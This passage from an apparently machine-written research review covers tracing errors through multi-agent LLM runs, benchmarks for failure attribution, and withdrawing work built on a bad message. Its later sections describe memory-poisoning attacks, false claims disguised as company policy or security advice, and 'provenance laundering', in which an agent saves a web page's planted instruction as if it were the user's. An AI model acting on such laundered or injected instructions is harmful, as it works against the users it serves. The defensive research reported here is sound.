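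The high survival rate on TRAIL is weaker evidence than it looks. An edge could pass after a single rerun, and the method compared corrected reruns with the original runs, not with reruns that still contained A. If B disappeared by chance in 30% of reruns, an edge with no real effect and the median number of reruns (16) would pass about 90% of the time. With a 10% chance of disappearing, it would still pass about 21% of the time.

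MAST's recorded conversations could not be rerun, so GPT-4o simulated what the agents would have done. In about 70% of those trials, the second judge could not observe an effect on B. Holding tool outputs fixed also limits the tests on both benchmarks, because an error that spreads by changing a database query, for example, could not change the result.

Hou and colleagues then used the graphs to help models find errors in runs. The default graph combines the validated edges with strong correlations that reruns had not confirmed. A model first lists the errors it finds, then checks for other errors that the graph links to them. F1 scores were higher with the graph in 28 of 30 comparisons. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model finds. For GPT-5, it rose from 50.8 to 53.0 on TRAIL's general questions, from 43.1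 to 63.3 on its programming tasks and from 31.5 to 35.9 on MAST.

To check whether the particular edges mattered, they also tried the same number of random edges as validated ones. The table shows F1 on each benchmark, averaged over the five open-weight models and calculated from the published scores.

| Benchmark | No graph | Random edges | Validated edges | Validated edges plus correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
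| TRAIL, general questions | 20.4 | 24.5 | 25.1 | 30.5 |
| TRAIL, programming | 10.9 | 18.6 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| MAST | 20.7 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 24.9 |

Random edges accounted for much of the gain, perhaps because any list of possible errors prompts the model to look again. Validated edges did little better than random ones on two of the three sets and worse on the third. The combined graph did best, but it also had more edges than the random graph. As with the rewired graphs in Zhao's study, better predictions do not show that the edges are right.

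Hou and colleagues built the graph from 80% of the runs and tested two models on the rest. F1 still rose by 2.4 and 8.4 points on TRAIL and by 1.9 and 12.4 on MAST, so the gains do not seem to come only from testing on the same runs used to build the graph.

The graph helped less with finding where an error occurred. On TRAIL's programming tasks, GPT-5 identified both the category and location of only 1.6% of errors with the graph and 1.4% without it. Hou and colleagues recommend the validated edges for explaining failures and choosing repairs, but have not yet tested whether repairs chosen this way make agents more successful.

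On the open-weight models, using the graph increased the average compute for one pass through TRAIL from 3.25 to 5.23 GPU-hours, and through MAST from 1.28 to 1.66. These figures exclude building the graph and validating its edges.

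## How accurately origins and amplifiers have been identified

Researchers score a tracing method by comparing its answers with labels, so they can score only what the annotators recorded. For the museum run, annotators might record a single decisive error at step 2. If researchers had injected the misreading themselves, they would know for certain that the error began there. To score amplifiers as well, they would need labels for the whole path, showing that the analysts inherited the error and the editor made it worse.

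| What the labels record | Benchmarks | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive step in each run | Who&When (184 failures), TraceElephant (220), LongRCA Bench (1,140) | Whether a method picks the step that annotators chose |
| One injected error in each run | Who&When Pro (12,326) | Whether a method finds a known origin |
| Every error and the links between errors | CEG-Bench (100) | Whether a method finds origins, amplifiers and the links between them |

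A method that named the editor in the museum run would get no credit under the Who&When or Who&When Pro rules, even if it correctly described the editor as an amplifier.

Some benchmarks mark several steps in a run but don't link them. The benchmark by In and colleagues keeps every step that any of its three specialists blamed. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks the steps that contributed to 88 failures of tool-using agents. *CatchBench* (2026) describes AgentProcessBench, whose annotators rated 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. Labels like these could mark steps 2 to 5 of the museum run as faulty, but they would not distinguish the misreading from the false confirmation.

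### Injected errors and the traces they leave

Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Who&When Pro*, created 12,326 failures from successful runs on 26 existing benchmarks. Their software replays the start of a run, adds an instruction to an agent's prompt that makes the agent commit an error, then lets the run continue without the instruction. The dataset's page, *whowhen pro*, lists 17 kinds of error, including poor delegation, failed communication and over-reliance on other agents. Each label gives the kind of error, the step and the responsible agent, but not what later agents did with the error.

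Many of the 6,257 text runs have only one agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested its method on 1,750 multi-agent text runs and left out the single-agent ones, on which it calls attribution "nearly saturated". But a high score on injected errors can be misleading, because the injection may leave marks unrelated to how the error spread.

The clearest example is the progress ledger that Guo and colleagues removed from the Magentic-One runs. A program that only looked for a mismatch with the ledger could have been right 78% of the time, about as often as the model Jev was when it read the whole log without the ledger. The runs from two other systems, DyLAN and MetaGPT, recorded whether each turn was injected or replayed, and Guo and colleagues removed those fields too.

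The wording of the injected step can also give it away, and this clue is harder to remove. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step by weighing its words, without seeing the task or the rest of the run, and picks the step with the highest score. Using only the agents' written reasoning, it found the injected error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents.

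The classifier didn't see earlier steps, so it can't have found these errors by checking against them. In one ALFAgent run, for example, the agent says it is ready to put down a book that it has not found. A reader can recognise the mistake only by knowing that an earlier step reported the book missing. The classifier must have reacted instead to the way agents write when they follow an instruction to make an error. Its largest weights were on common words such as "already", "so" and "now", and deleting the phrases that recurred across error steps reduced its accuracy only to 98.4%.

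A second flaw in ALFAgent's runs is that the written reasoning stops at the injected error in 310 of the 311, because the software recorded no reasoning after it resumed the run. Choosing the last step with any reasoning therefore almost always identifies the injected error.

Language models that had not been trained on these runs did much worse than the classifier. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors, Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2% and o3 found 56.3%, so the newer Claude model had no advantage. These models did not seem to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by only 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 9 for Claude Sonnet 5.

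By contrast, two small models trained on the labels, with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, scored between 99.7% and 100% on the original runs, but with reasoning added after the error, the smaller one lost about 98 points and the larger one 31 to 36. They had learned to depend on a quirk of the recording software. AgenTracer-8B and GraphTracer also trained partly on injected errors, but they did well on the natural failures in Who&When, so they must have learned more than such a quirk.

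Injected errors can also change which method looks best. Xu and Gao reanalysed AFTraj, a benchmark whose test set contains 108 injected and 55 natural failures. Each method processes a run turn by turn and must identify the first faulty turn. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Method | Injected | Natural | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier that sees only the current turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
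| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| Classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal values | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |

The word classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall, although it finds only a fifth of the natural failures. The classifier in the last row ranks first only because 66% of the failures are injected. If that share fell below 63%, DeepSeek would score higher.

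Part of the gap between injected and natural failures may come from differences between the tasks. All of AFTraj's programming failures are injected, while most failures in its agentic tasks are natural. Within the agentic tasks, the word classifier did only 12.5 points better on injected failures than on natural ones, and with 68 cases that difference could be due to chance.

Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. In Aegis, a benchmark for identifying which agents were at fault, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao gave credit only for naming exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A test of amplifier identification would need the same strict scoring, since a method could find every amplifier by accusing every step.

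### Eight methods with one model

Published scores are hard to compare because each research group uses its own models and settings. Guo and colleagues therefore rebuilt seven other methods to use Jev, the model that makes BLADE's judgements, and ran all eight on 1,228 failures. No method was given the correct answer to the task. The table shows the share of runs in which each method found the labelled step. The average weights the five sets equally.

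| Method | Who&When, hand-built (58) | Who&When, automatically assembled (126) | Pro, Magentic-One (811) | Pro, DyLAN (152) | Pro, MetaGPT (81) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole run at once | 24.1% | 50.0% | 78.7% | 52.6% | 54.3% | 52.0% |
| Read step by step | 27.6% | 39.7% | 76.0% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 48.5% |
| Halve the run repeatedly | 31.0% | 45.2% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% |
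| TRIAGE | 22.4% | 44.4% | 79.9% | 48.0% | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| FALAT | 20.7% | 37.3% | 69.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 39.7% |
| ErrorProbe | 20.7% | 39.7% | 74.7% | 42.1% | 29.6% | 41.4% |
| TrajDebug | 22.4% | 47.6% | 80.0% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 51.2% |
| BLADE | 31.0% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 56.6% | 65.4% | 57.6% |

TRIAGE ranks steps by how suspicious they look and by their place in the structure of the run. ErrorProbe proposes explanations and checks them along dependency paths, and FALAT's search also follows dependencies. TrajDebug follows each error to see whether a later step fixed it. On average, none of these four methods beat reading the whole run at once. Only BLADE did, which fits the finding that its audits of handoffs helped more than its links did.

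BLADE's average lead of 5.6 percentage points over reading the run at once has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.6. The equal weighting increases this lead. On MetaGPT, BLADE gained nine correct answers in only 81 runs, and those nine account for about two-fifths of the average lead. When all runs are pooled, the lead is 3.4 points, with BLADE finding 881 of the 1,228 labelled steps (71.7%) and reading at once finding 839 (68.3%).

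BLADE found 18 of the 58 labelled steps in the hand-built runs, the same number as the method that repeatedly halves the run. Tracing should matter most in these runs because they have the longest logs. BLADE was also less accurate at tracing injected errors in longer runs. In the Magentic-One runs, its accuracy was 78.8% when agents took four to seven steps and 56.1% when they took more.

The rebuilt methods differ from the originals in that every judgement is a choice among fixed options and ErrorProbe cannot test its explanations by running tools. FALAT's published scores on Who&When, which came from its best configurations, are more than eight points higher than the rebuilt version's on each set of runs. With the published scores, FALAT would rank above reading the whole run at once on the hand-built runs but still below it on the others.

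Results from another model also suggest caution about using Jev alone to rank methods. Jev found 42% of the labelled steps in Who&When by reading each whole log in one pass, and 47% with BLADE. In the DeFA experiments, GLM-5.2 found 17.9% in one pass and 52.7% with DeFA's two graphs. The benefit of tracing may therefore depend heavily on how well the model does without it.

### CEG-Bench

None of these tests can show whether a method recognises an amplifier. Yang, Wang and colleagues built CEG-Bench to score the whole path (*From Anomalies to Failures*, 2026). It contains a causal error graph for each of 100 failed runs. The graphs separate three things that investigators often call errors. An *anomaly* is a harmless oddity, such as a repeated search. An *error* is a mistake that helped cause the failure, and a *failure* is the bad outcome itself.

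Each error in a graph is linked to an event in the run and has a mechanism, such as planning or execution, and one of three roles. *Root* errors correspond to origins. *Propagated* errors result from earlier errors, so they include both carriers and new mistakes caused by earlier ones. *Amplification* errors are involved in making another error worse. The 100 graphs contain 391 errors, of which 130 are root, 155 propagated and 106 amplification. They also contain 266 "causes" edges and 61 "amplifies" edges between errors, and 422 edges from errors to failures.

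After each revision of a graph, the software gives the amplification role to any error at either end of an "amplifies" edge, so the role includes errors that are amplified but don't amplify others. There are 61 such edges, so at most 61 errors can amplify another one, and at least 45 of the 106 errors with the role do not amplify anything in the graph. The rule could also hide an origin. If annotators drew an "amplifies" edge from the museum editor's "confirmed" to the research agent's misreading, both errors would get the amplification role, and the misreading would no longer count as a root.

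Claude Code, an AI programming agent running Claude Opus 4.7, drafted each graph and revised it after a separate analysis tool reviewed it. Claude Code and Codex, a similar agent running GPT-5.5, then criticised and edited the graph until neither raised objections. Yang and colleagues started with 150 failed runs and kept the 100 on which the two agents agreed. These runs may be easier to diagnose than the average failure because the disputed ones were removed.

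All 150 runs came from the model GLM-4.6 working on customer service, web research or programming tasks. Each log records one assistant's reasoning, its tool calls and the replies it received. The benchmark can so test whether a method detects that an agent misread a table, as at step 2 of the museum run. Its logs contain nothing like steps 3 to 5, where other agents receive the wrong figure and have to decide whether to trust it.

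### How well CEG-Agent recovers the graphs

Yang and colleagues also built CEG-Agent, a system that draws these graphs. It divides the log into events, identifies the failure, proposes errors that could explain it and links them. A program then checks the graph for structural faults, such as an edge that leads to a missing node. A model reviews the questions that need judgement, such as whether an oddity contributed to the failure.

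They scored the graphs in two ways. Lenient scoring pairs each proposed error with the most similar one in the reference graph, based on event, mechanism, role and wording. Exact scoring accepts an error only if its event and mechanism match the reference, and an edge only if it joins two such errors. Both use F1 scores from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the best version of CEG-Agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7. The last column compares the AI-written labels with graphs by human experts.

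| Score | CEG-Agent, all 100 runs | CEG-Agent, 85 runs with errors in the reference | AI labels compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, lenient | 51.6 | 48.6 | 71.5 |
| Errors, lenient | 46.7 | 53.8 | 76.3 |
| Causal edges, lenient | 42.4 | 32.2 | 58.0 |
| Overall, exact | 20.5 | 24.1 | 47.1 |
| Errors, exact | 20.5 | 24.1 | 52.4 |
| "Causes" and "amplifies" edges, exact | 2.0 | 2.4 | 20.1 |

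The middle column matters because 15 of the reference graphs contain no errors. The annotators, who saw only the log and not the outcome of the task, found nothing in those runs that would explain a failure. Lenient scoring gives every system 100 for the causal edges in such a run, which adds about 15 points to the headline figure of 42.4. Exact scoring gives zero, so its figures are slightly too low.

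The exact edge score is very low mainly because CEG-Agent matched only 91 of the 391 errors (23%). If it matched the two ends of an edge independently, it would match both ends of only about 5% of edges, and it could still link those incorrectly.

The exact score counts "causes" and "amplifies" edges together, so it doesn't separately measure how well a system recognises amplification. The closest substitute is the share of errors found in each role.

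| Role in the reference graph | Errors | CEG-Agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | CEG-Agent, GPT-5.5 | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 130 | 23.1% | 21.5% | 13.1% | 2.3% |
| Propagated | 155 | 27.1% | 18.7% | 16.1% | 9.0% |
| Amplification | 106 | 17.9% | 14.2% | 16.0% | 7.5% |

In this comparison, Claude Code and Codex received the same division of the log into events as CEG-Agent. With Claude, CEG-Agent found 30 of the root errors and 19 of the amplification errors. These totals match the number of errors it placed at the right event with the right mechanism, so an error apparently counted as found even if CEG-Agent got its role wrong. It may therefore have labelled some of the 19 as something other than amplification errors.

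Overall, CEG-Agent scored only 2.0 points higher than Claude Code under lenient scoring and 1.2 points higher under exact scoring. Its lead over Codex was larger, at 13.6 and 6.5 points. With three other models, CEG-Agent scored between 43.7 and 46.7 under lenient scoring. One of them, Qwen3.7-Max, had the highest exact edge score of any model, at only 2.3.

Claude may have had an advantage, since the same model drafted the reference graphs. To check the labels, eight people with graduate training in computer science made their own graphs of the 100 runs and settled their disagreements by discussion. Under exact scoring, CEG-Agent scored 20.5 with Claude and 16.9 with GPT-5.5 against the AI labels, and 22.6 and 22.4 against the human ones, so Claude's lead fell from 3.6 points to 0.2. Under lenient scoring, Claude led by about five points with either set of labels.

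The AI labels matched the experts' graphs well on which errors occurred, with a lenient score of 76.3, but scored 20.1 on exact edges between errors. A system that reproduced the AI labels perfectly would therefore still disagree with the experts on most of those edges.

### Whether the diagnosis helps with repairs

Yang and colleagues tested whether an agent could use the graphs to fix its mistakes. They gave the agent a second attempt at each of the 100 tasks, with a hint from the AI-written reference graph. The table gives the number of successes, calculated from the published percentages.

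| Hint | Customer service (36) | Web research (29) | Programming (35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general note to try again | 28 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| What the failure was | 33 | 3 | 6 | 42 |
| Which errors caused it | 29 | 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Only the errors most worth fixing | 30 | 5 | 3 | 38 |

The agent succeeded at 35 tasks with no information about what had gone wrong. It succeeded at 42 when given a description of the failure, and at slightly fewer when given a list of the errors that caused it. These differences could be due to chance, and Yang and colleagues call the results directional. The results don't show that listing the errors helped more than describing the failure, except perhaps in web research.

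The errors "most worth fixing" were those with a high or medium *repair value*, an estimate of whether correcting that error alone would prevent or greatly reduce the failure. Yang and colleagues calculated the reference values from the graph, without rerunning anything. Only 13 of the 391 errors had a high repair value.

Their formula can undervalue origins. Its largest component measures how many of the other errors would lose every path to the failure if a given error were deleted. Suppose the museum run had one error at each of steps 2 to 5, linked as before, and only the editor's error led directly to the failure. Deleting the editor's error would cut off the other three, or 0.75 of the total. Deleting the research agent's misreading would cut off none, because the formula leaves the analysts' and editor's errors in place.

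If the misreading has no "amplifies" edge, the published weights give it at most 0.32 out of 1, a low value. The editor's error gets a medium value if it has the amplification role. The hint about which errors are most worth fixing would then include the amplifier but leave out the origin, even though correcting the misreading would have prevented all the other errors.

### How far people agree on the labels

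The experts' trouble with edges fits a wider pattern in which people agree well on broad judgements about a failure but less well on its exact location. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators classified failures in software tasks by cause, for example whether the agent or the task itself was defective. Their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An AI judge that could run the code reached 0.83. AgentProcessBench's annotators agreed 89.1% of the time on whether a step was correct, neutral or incorrect.

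In TraceElephant, agreement between annotators on the decisive step was only 0.64 before they discussed their answers. Experts differ over which step induced the failure in up to about 60% of cases, according to In and colleagues. These measures are not directly comparable, but a method can hardly be expected to match an expert's label more often than a second expert would.

In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at locating errors than their scores suggest. On Who&When, a model gets no credit for naming a step other than the labeled one, even if a reasonable analyst might also have blamed that step. When the researchers asked a model about the same run several times, it named different steps, which matched the views of different specialists.

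Checking several guesses against several accepted answers will produce more matches even if the model is no better at diagnosis. Xu and Gao's audit also found that some high scores on injected errors reflect wording rather than understanding.

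## Finding and withdrawing everything that drew on a bad message

Correcting the research agent's report does not correct the work other agents have already built on it. In the museum run, the daily visitor figure, the ticket income, the editor's summary and the final answer would still be wrong. A forward trace lists these steps, and the investigator then has to decide what to do with each one.

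```
withdraw(bad_step, false_claim, graph):
    affected = every step reachable from bad_step by following edges forward
    stop agents from using bad_step or anything in affected
    correct bad_step, if the right information is available
    for each step in affected, earliest first:
        if it neither states nor relies on false_claim:
            return it to use
        else if every source it needs is back in use:
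            recompute it, check it and return it to use
        else:
            keep it withdrawn
```

The loop has to check each step for the false claim because a forward trace also includes steps that corrected it. If the editor had read both analyses, gone back to the table and written 1.2 million, step 5 would still be in the trace, but withdrawing it would remove a correct figure. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar check for agents' memories. A model proposes older items that new information might undermine, and a verifier then looks for an actual conflict. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel itinerary, but a later conversation about trains does not.

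### Extra edges and missing edges

In the museum run, tracing forward from step 2 along use edges reaches steps 3 to 6, all of which contain or rely on the error. Tracing along read edges reaches the same four steps, because every agent that worked after the research agent drew on its report, directly or indirectly.

Suppose another agent took the opening hours from the museum's website. The shared transcript put the research agent's report in that agent's input, but the agent did not use the report. A trace along read edges would withdraw the opening hours too, although they are correct. In the 50-step run with a shared transcript, a trace from a mistake at step 5 would withdraw all 45 later steps.

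A missing edge leaves bad work in use. Without the edge from step 2 to step 4, the trace would reach steps 3, 5 and 6 but miss step 4. The ticket income would stay ten times too high, and the editor could pick up the wrong figure from it again.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, call these two mistakes over-invalidation and under-invalidation. They tested a memory system on 300 questions about facts that had changed. Without the forward trace, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark supplied the dependency edges, so the test does not show how the system would perform with a faulty graph.

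An investigator can limit both mistakes by using read edges to decide what to pause, then checking the paused work more closely to decide what to discard. Pausing may delay sound work, but the investigator can release it after the check.

### Rebuilding withdrawn work

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies forward tracing to stored summaries, saved tool results and learned procedures. The method withdraws every affected item before repairing any, so agents cannot use the old versions in the meantime. It then rebuilds items from sources that are still valid, and returns an item to use only if the item passes a check and everything it depends on has also been repaired.

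Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so the system chooses the set of repairs with the highest score:

score = total value of the repaired items − λ × total cost of repairing them

The weight λ sets how much recomputation counts against value. Suppose the final answer in the museum run is worth 2, the other three affected steps have no value of their own, and recomputing each of the four takes one unit of work. The final answer depends on the other three, so the system must repair all four or none. With λ = 0.3, the setting used in the main experiments, repairing them scores 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8, so the system repairs all four. With λ = 0.6, the score is −0.4, so they stay withdrawn.

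Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, which left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to agents. MemoRepair left none, but that result follows from its design and assumes a complete record of what influenced what.

The experiments are more informative about how much work the system could recover. On tool-use tasks, MemoRepair restored 45.1% of the candidates for repair when a source was corrected, but only 22.4% when a source was deleted. On long memory tasks, the figures were 33.1% and 5.1%. Many items could not be rebuilt without the deleted source, just as the museum analysts could not calculate anything without a visitor figure. Attempting every possible repair restored only slightly more, and MemoRepair used 57% to 76% of the resources that approach required.

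Recomputed work also needs checking because a language model may make a new mistake. *MemShift* (2026) contrasts agent memory with build systems, which recompile the parts of a program affected by a change and can rely on getting the same result from the same inputs.

### MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) records ancestry in a memory that several agents share. Each record contains its text, an owner, the agents allowed to read it and a list called *derived_from*. When an agent writes a record, the software fills this list with the memories the agent retrieved and the sources visible to it at that step. These are read edges, so a record can inherit a bad ancestor that the agent never used.

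The list preserves a record's history even when the wording changes. Suppose one agent saves a note from a poisoned document, one with planted false or harmful content, and another agent summarises the note. The summary may share no phrase with the document, but the summary's list leads to the note, and the note's list leads to the document.

Access permissions also carry over from sources to summaries. If one record is open to agents A, B and C and another to B, C and D, a summary of both is open only to B and C. If no agent has access to all the sources, only the summary's author can read it. This stops a summary from exposing private information to agents that could not read the original records.

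MAP-Graph limits the spread of bad information at two points. When an agent searches the memory, the system first removes records the agent may not read, then ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score. The trust score falls each time information is summarized, and falls sharply if any ancestor is poisoned, private or revoked. For example, if a summary's only source has a trust value of 0.8 but is marked as poisoned, the summary's trust score is about 0.17.

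The system checks again before an agent acts. The best supporting record must score at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The system also blocks a high-risk action if any supporting record has an untrusted, private or revoked ancestor. Affected records are marked but stay in the store, so an investigator can still examine them.

Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph and seven alternatives on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software and research. The table compares MAP-Graph with three of them. Shared vector memory ranks records only by similarity to the query. An adapted version of MemLineage checks ancestry before high-risk actions. Flat provenance stores the same labels as MAP-Graph but never traces a record's parents.

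| System | Task success | Exact decision correct | Unsafe actions | Poisoning attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vector memory | 67.3% | 40.9% | 28.4% | 30.9% |
| Adapted MemLineage | 74.4% | 51.1% | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| Flat provenance | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% | 36.4% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Task success is higher than exact accuracy because it counts any safe intervention as a success when an action should not go ahead, even if the system chose the wrong one. MAP-Graph made 737 wrong decisions. In 601 of them it chose the wrong safe intervention, in 95 it interfered with an acceptable action, and in 41 it allowed a forbidden one.

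Recording the ancestry alone was not enough. Poisoning attacks succeeded 34.9% of the time without the check before actions, and 32.9% of the time without the rules for affected records. Removing the access filter raised task success slightly, to 96.0%, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden record then succeeded.

The tasks came from templates, the actions were simulated, and each system was run in full only once. Wang and colleagues say that three of the alternatives, including MemLineage, are adaptations of published systems, not complete reproductions. With a different model, GLM-4-9B, MAP-Graph produced fewer unsafe actions than flat provenance but had a lower success rate (86.3% against 88.9%).

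The benchmark also gave MAP-Graph labels for poisoned, private and revoked sources. The system carries these labels forward but does not infer them from the text. It also has no general way to resolve conflicts, so if two agents saved different visitor figures, it would keep both without marking either as out of date. It would also have missed the museum error, because the research agent's report came from a sound table and MAP-Graph does not compare the report with the table.

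### Marks that agents never see

Marking a record as bad has no effect if the software keeps giving it to agents. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a cancelled policy and its replacement. Even with the cancelled policy marked as revoked, two of the systems returned it in every scenario and ranked it above the current one. One of these, mem0, did so only because the researchers had switched off its default filter.

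With these two systems, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling agents to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the retrieved text did not show which policy was outdated. When the software removed revoked records before agents saw them, they took no unsafe actions.

### Checking claims before they spread

The protective layer in *From Spark to Fire* is meant to stop a bad claim before other agents build on it. Xie and colleagues place the layer between the agents. It splits each outgoing message into claims and compares them with a graph of claims it has already confirmed. It labels a claim green if a confirmed claim supports it, red if one contradicts it, and yellow if neither applies.

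The layer forwards green claims. Operators choose one of three policies for yellow claims. The fastest policy forwards them with a warning that they are unverified. The balanced policy verifies those from influential agents, such as those that combine other agents' work, and the strict policy verifies them all. If a message contains a red claim, the layer holds the message, sends its author the rejected claim with the conflicting evidence, and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the layer drops any claims that are still red and forwards the rest.

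If the layer had already confirmed the table's figure of 1.2 million, it should have blocked the research agent's report before either analyst read it. If it had not confirmed that figure, the report's 12 million would be a yellow claim, and the fastest policy would pass it on with a warning. The balanced policy might not check it until the editor repeated it at step 5.

Xie and colleagues tested the layer by inserting false claims into three agent frameworks. Some claims were stated plainly, and others were disguised as company policy or urgent security advice. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final output stayed free of the false claim. The column for disguised claims, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the plain ones, which usually failed to spread anyway.

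| Protection | All claims | Disguised claims | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 6% | 101 | 13,212 |
| Layer, fastest policy | 89% | 86% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Layer, balanced policy | 93% | 90% | 179 | 30,947 |
| Layer, strict policy | 94% | 93% | 215 | 56,314 |

The fastest policy provided most of the benefit. The strict policy used 2.7 times as many tokens to protect another 5% of tasks. In a separate test with no protection, agents used an average of 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds per task.

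Blocking mattered more than detection here too. When the layer identified false claims but did not block them, only 3.1% of outputs stayed clean. When it judged whole messages instead of separate claims, 40.0% stayed clean.

Results were less reliable in LangGraph, where the fastest policy protected only 20% of data-analysis tasks from claims disguised as policy. The small model that compares claims may be part of the problem. Its output matched human labels 71.2% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.48 out of 1, which suggests that it handled at least one type of comparison poorly.

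The layer acts on messages before it releases them, and the published procedure has no step for recalling a claim that later turns out to be false. Investigators can run the layer on old logs to rebuild the graph of claims and trace a false claim forward, but the experiments did not measure how accurately it does this.

### Lineage lost through paraphrase

An agent that read the figure of 12 million might save the note "attendance has recovered strongly". A search for the wrong number would not find this note, and a forward trace would not reach it if the software did not record the note's sources.

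In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how attackers can exploit this loss. In their example, an agent reads an instruction on a web page and saves it as though it were part of the user's usual workflow. The saved memory keeps the instruction but no record that it came from an untrusted page. On one set of tasks, this happened to 95.8–100% of the malicious content, even when few of the attacks led to a harmful action.

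Filters that examined the saved text were unreliable. With one model, a content filter cut the attack success rate from 93% to 20% on one set of cases but left it at 93% on another. Xu and colleagues therefore had the software record the text's source separately, in a place where the model could not rewrite it. With those records intact, no unauthorised high-risk action got through. Identifiers that the software saved when the agent wrote the note thus still work after paraphrasing, which defeats methods that match text.

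### Actions outside the system

Suppose an agent had already emailed the inflated ticket income figure to the museum's bank. Withdrawing the second analysis would not recall the email. The forward trace has to include such actions so that someone can send a correction.

When a belief turns out to be wrong, *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) revokes beliefs derived from it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It logs that reversible actions must be undone and records irreversible ones, such as a refund, as "leaked". A check of 5.5 million possible states found no case in which it skipped this bookkeeping, but the system does not undo the actions itself. It also cannot repair anything whose source nobody recorded.

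MemTX tries to avoid leaks by holding back irreversible actions while relevant records await approval. However, a misreading stated confidently could pass MemTX's approval checks if the memory did not already contain the correct figure.

### Claims with other support

Some claims should be kept even after one of their sources is withdrawn. Suppose the final answer also said that the museum had opened every day, and the research agent's report and the museum's website both supported this. After withdrawing the report, the investigator should keep the claim, because the website is enough to support it.

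*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) connects memory repair with truth maintenance systems, an older kind of software that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when its reasons fail. *MemShift* notes that a version from 1986 labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it rests on. The claim about opening every day would have two such sets, one containing the report and the other the website, and either would be enough to keep it. The figure of 12 million seems to have two as well, one for each analysis, but both depend on the same misreading, so withdrawing that misreading would remove all its support.

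MAP-Graph would block a high-risk action if one supporting record had a bad ancestor, even if another record were enough to support the action.

Saving a true claim is harder still when it shares a record with a false one. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways to clean a poisoned memory, and deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best. But when a harmful instruction was inside an otherwise sound record from a trusted source, none of the automatic methods could remove it without losing the good information. The software's recovery tool sets such records aside for a person to review.
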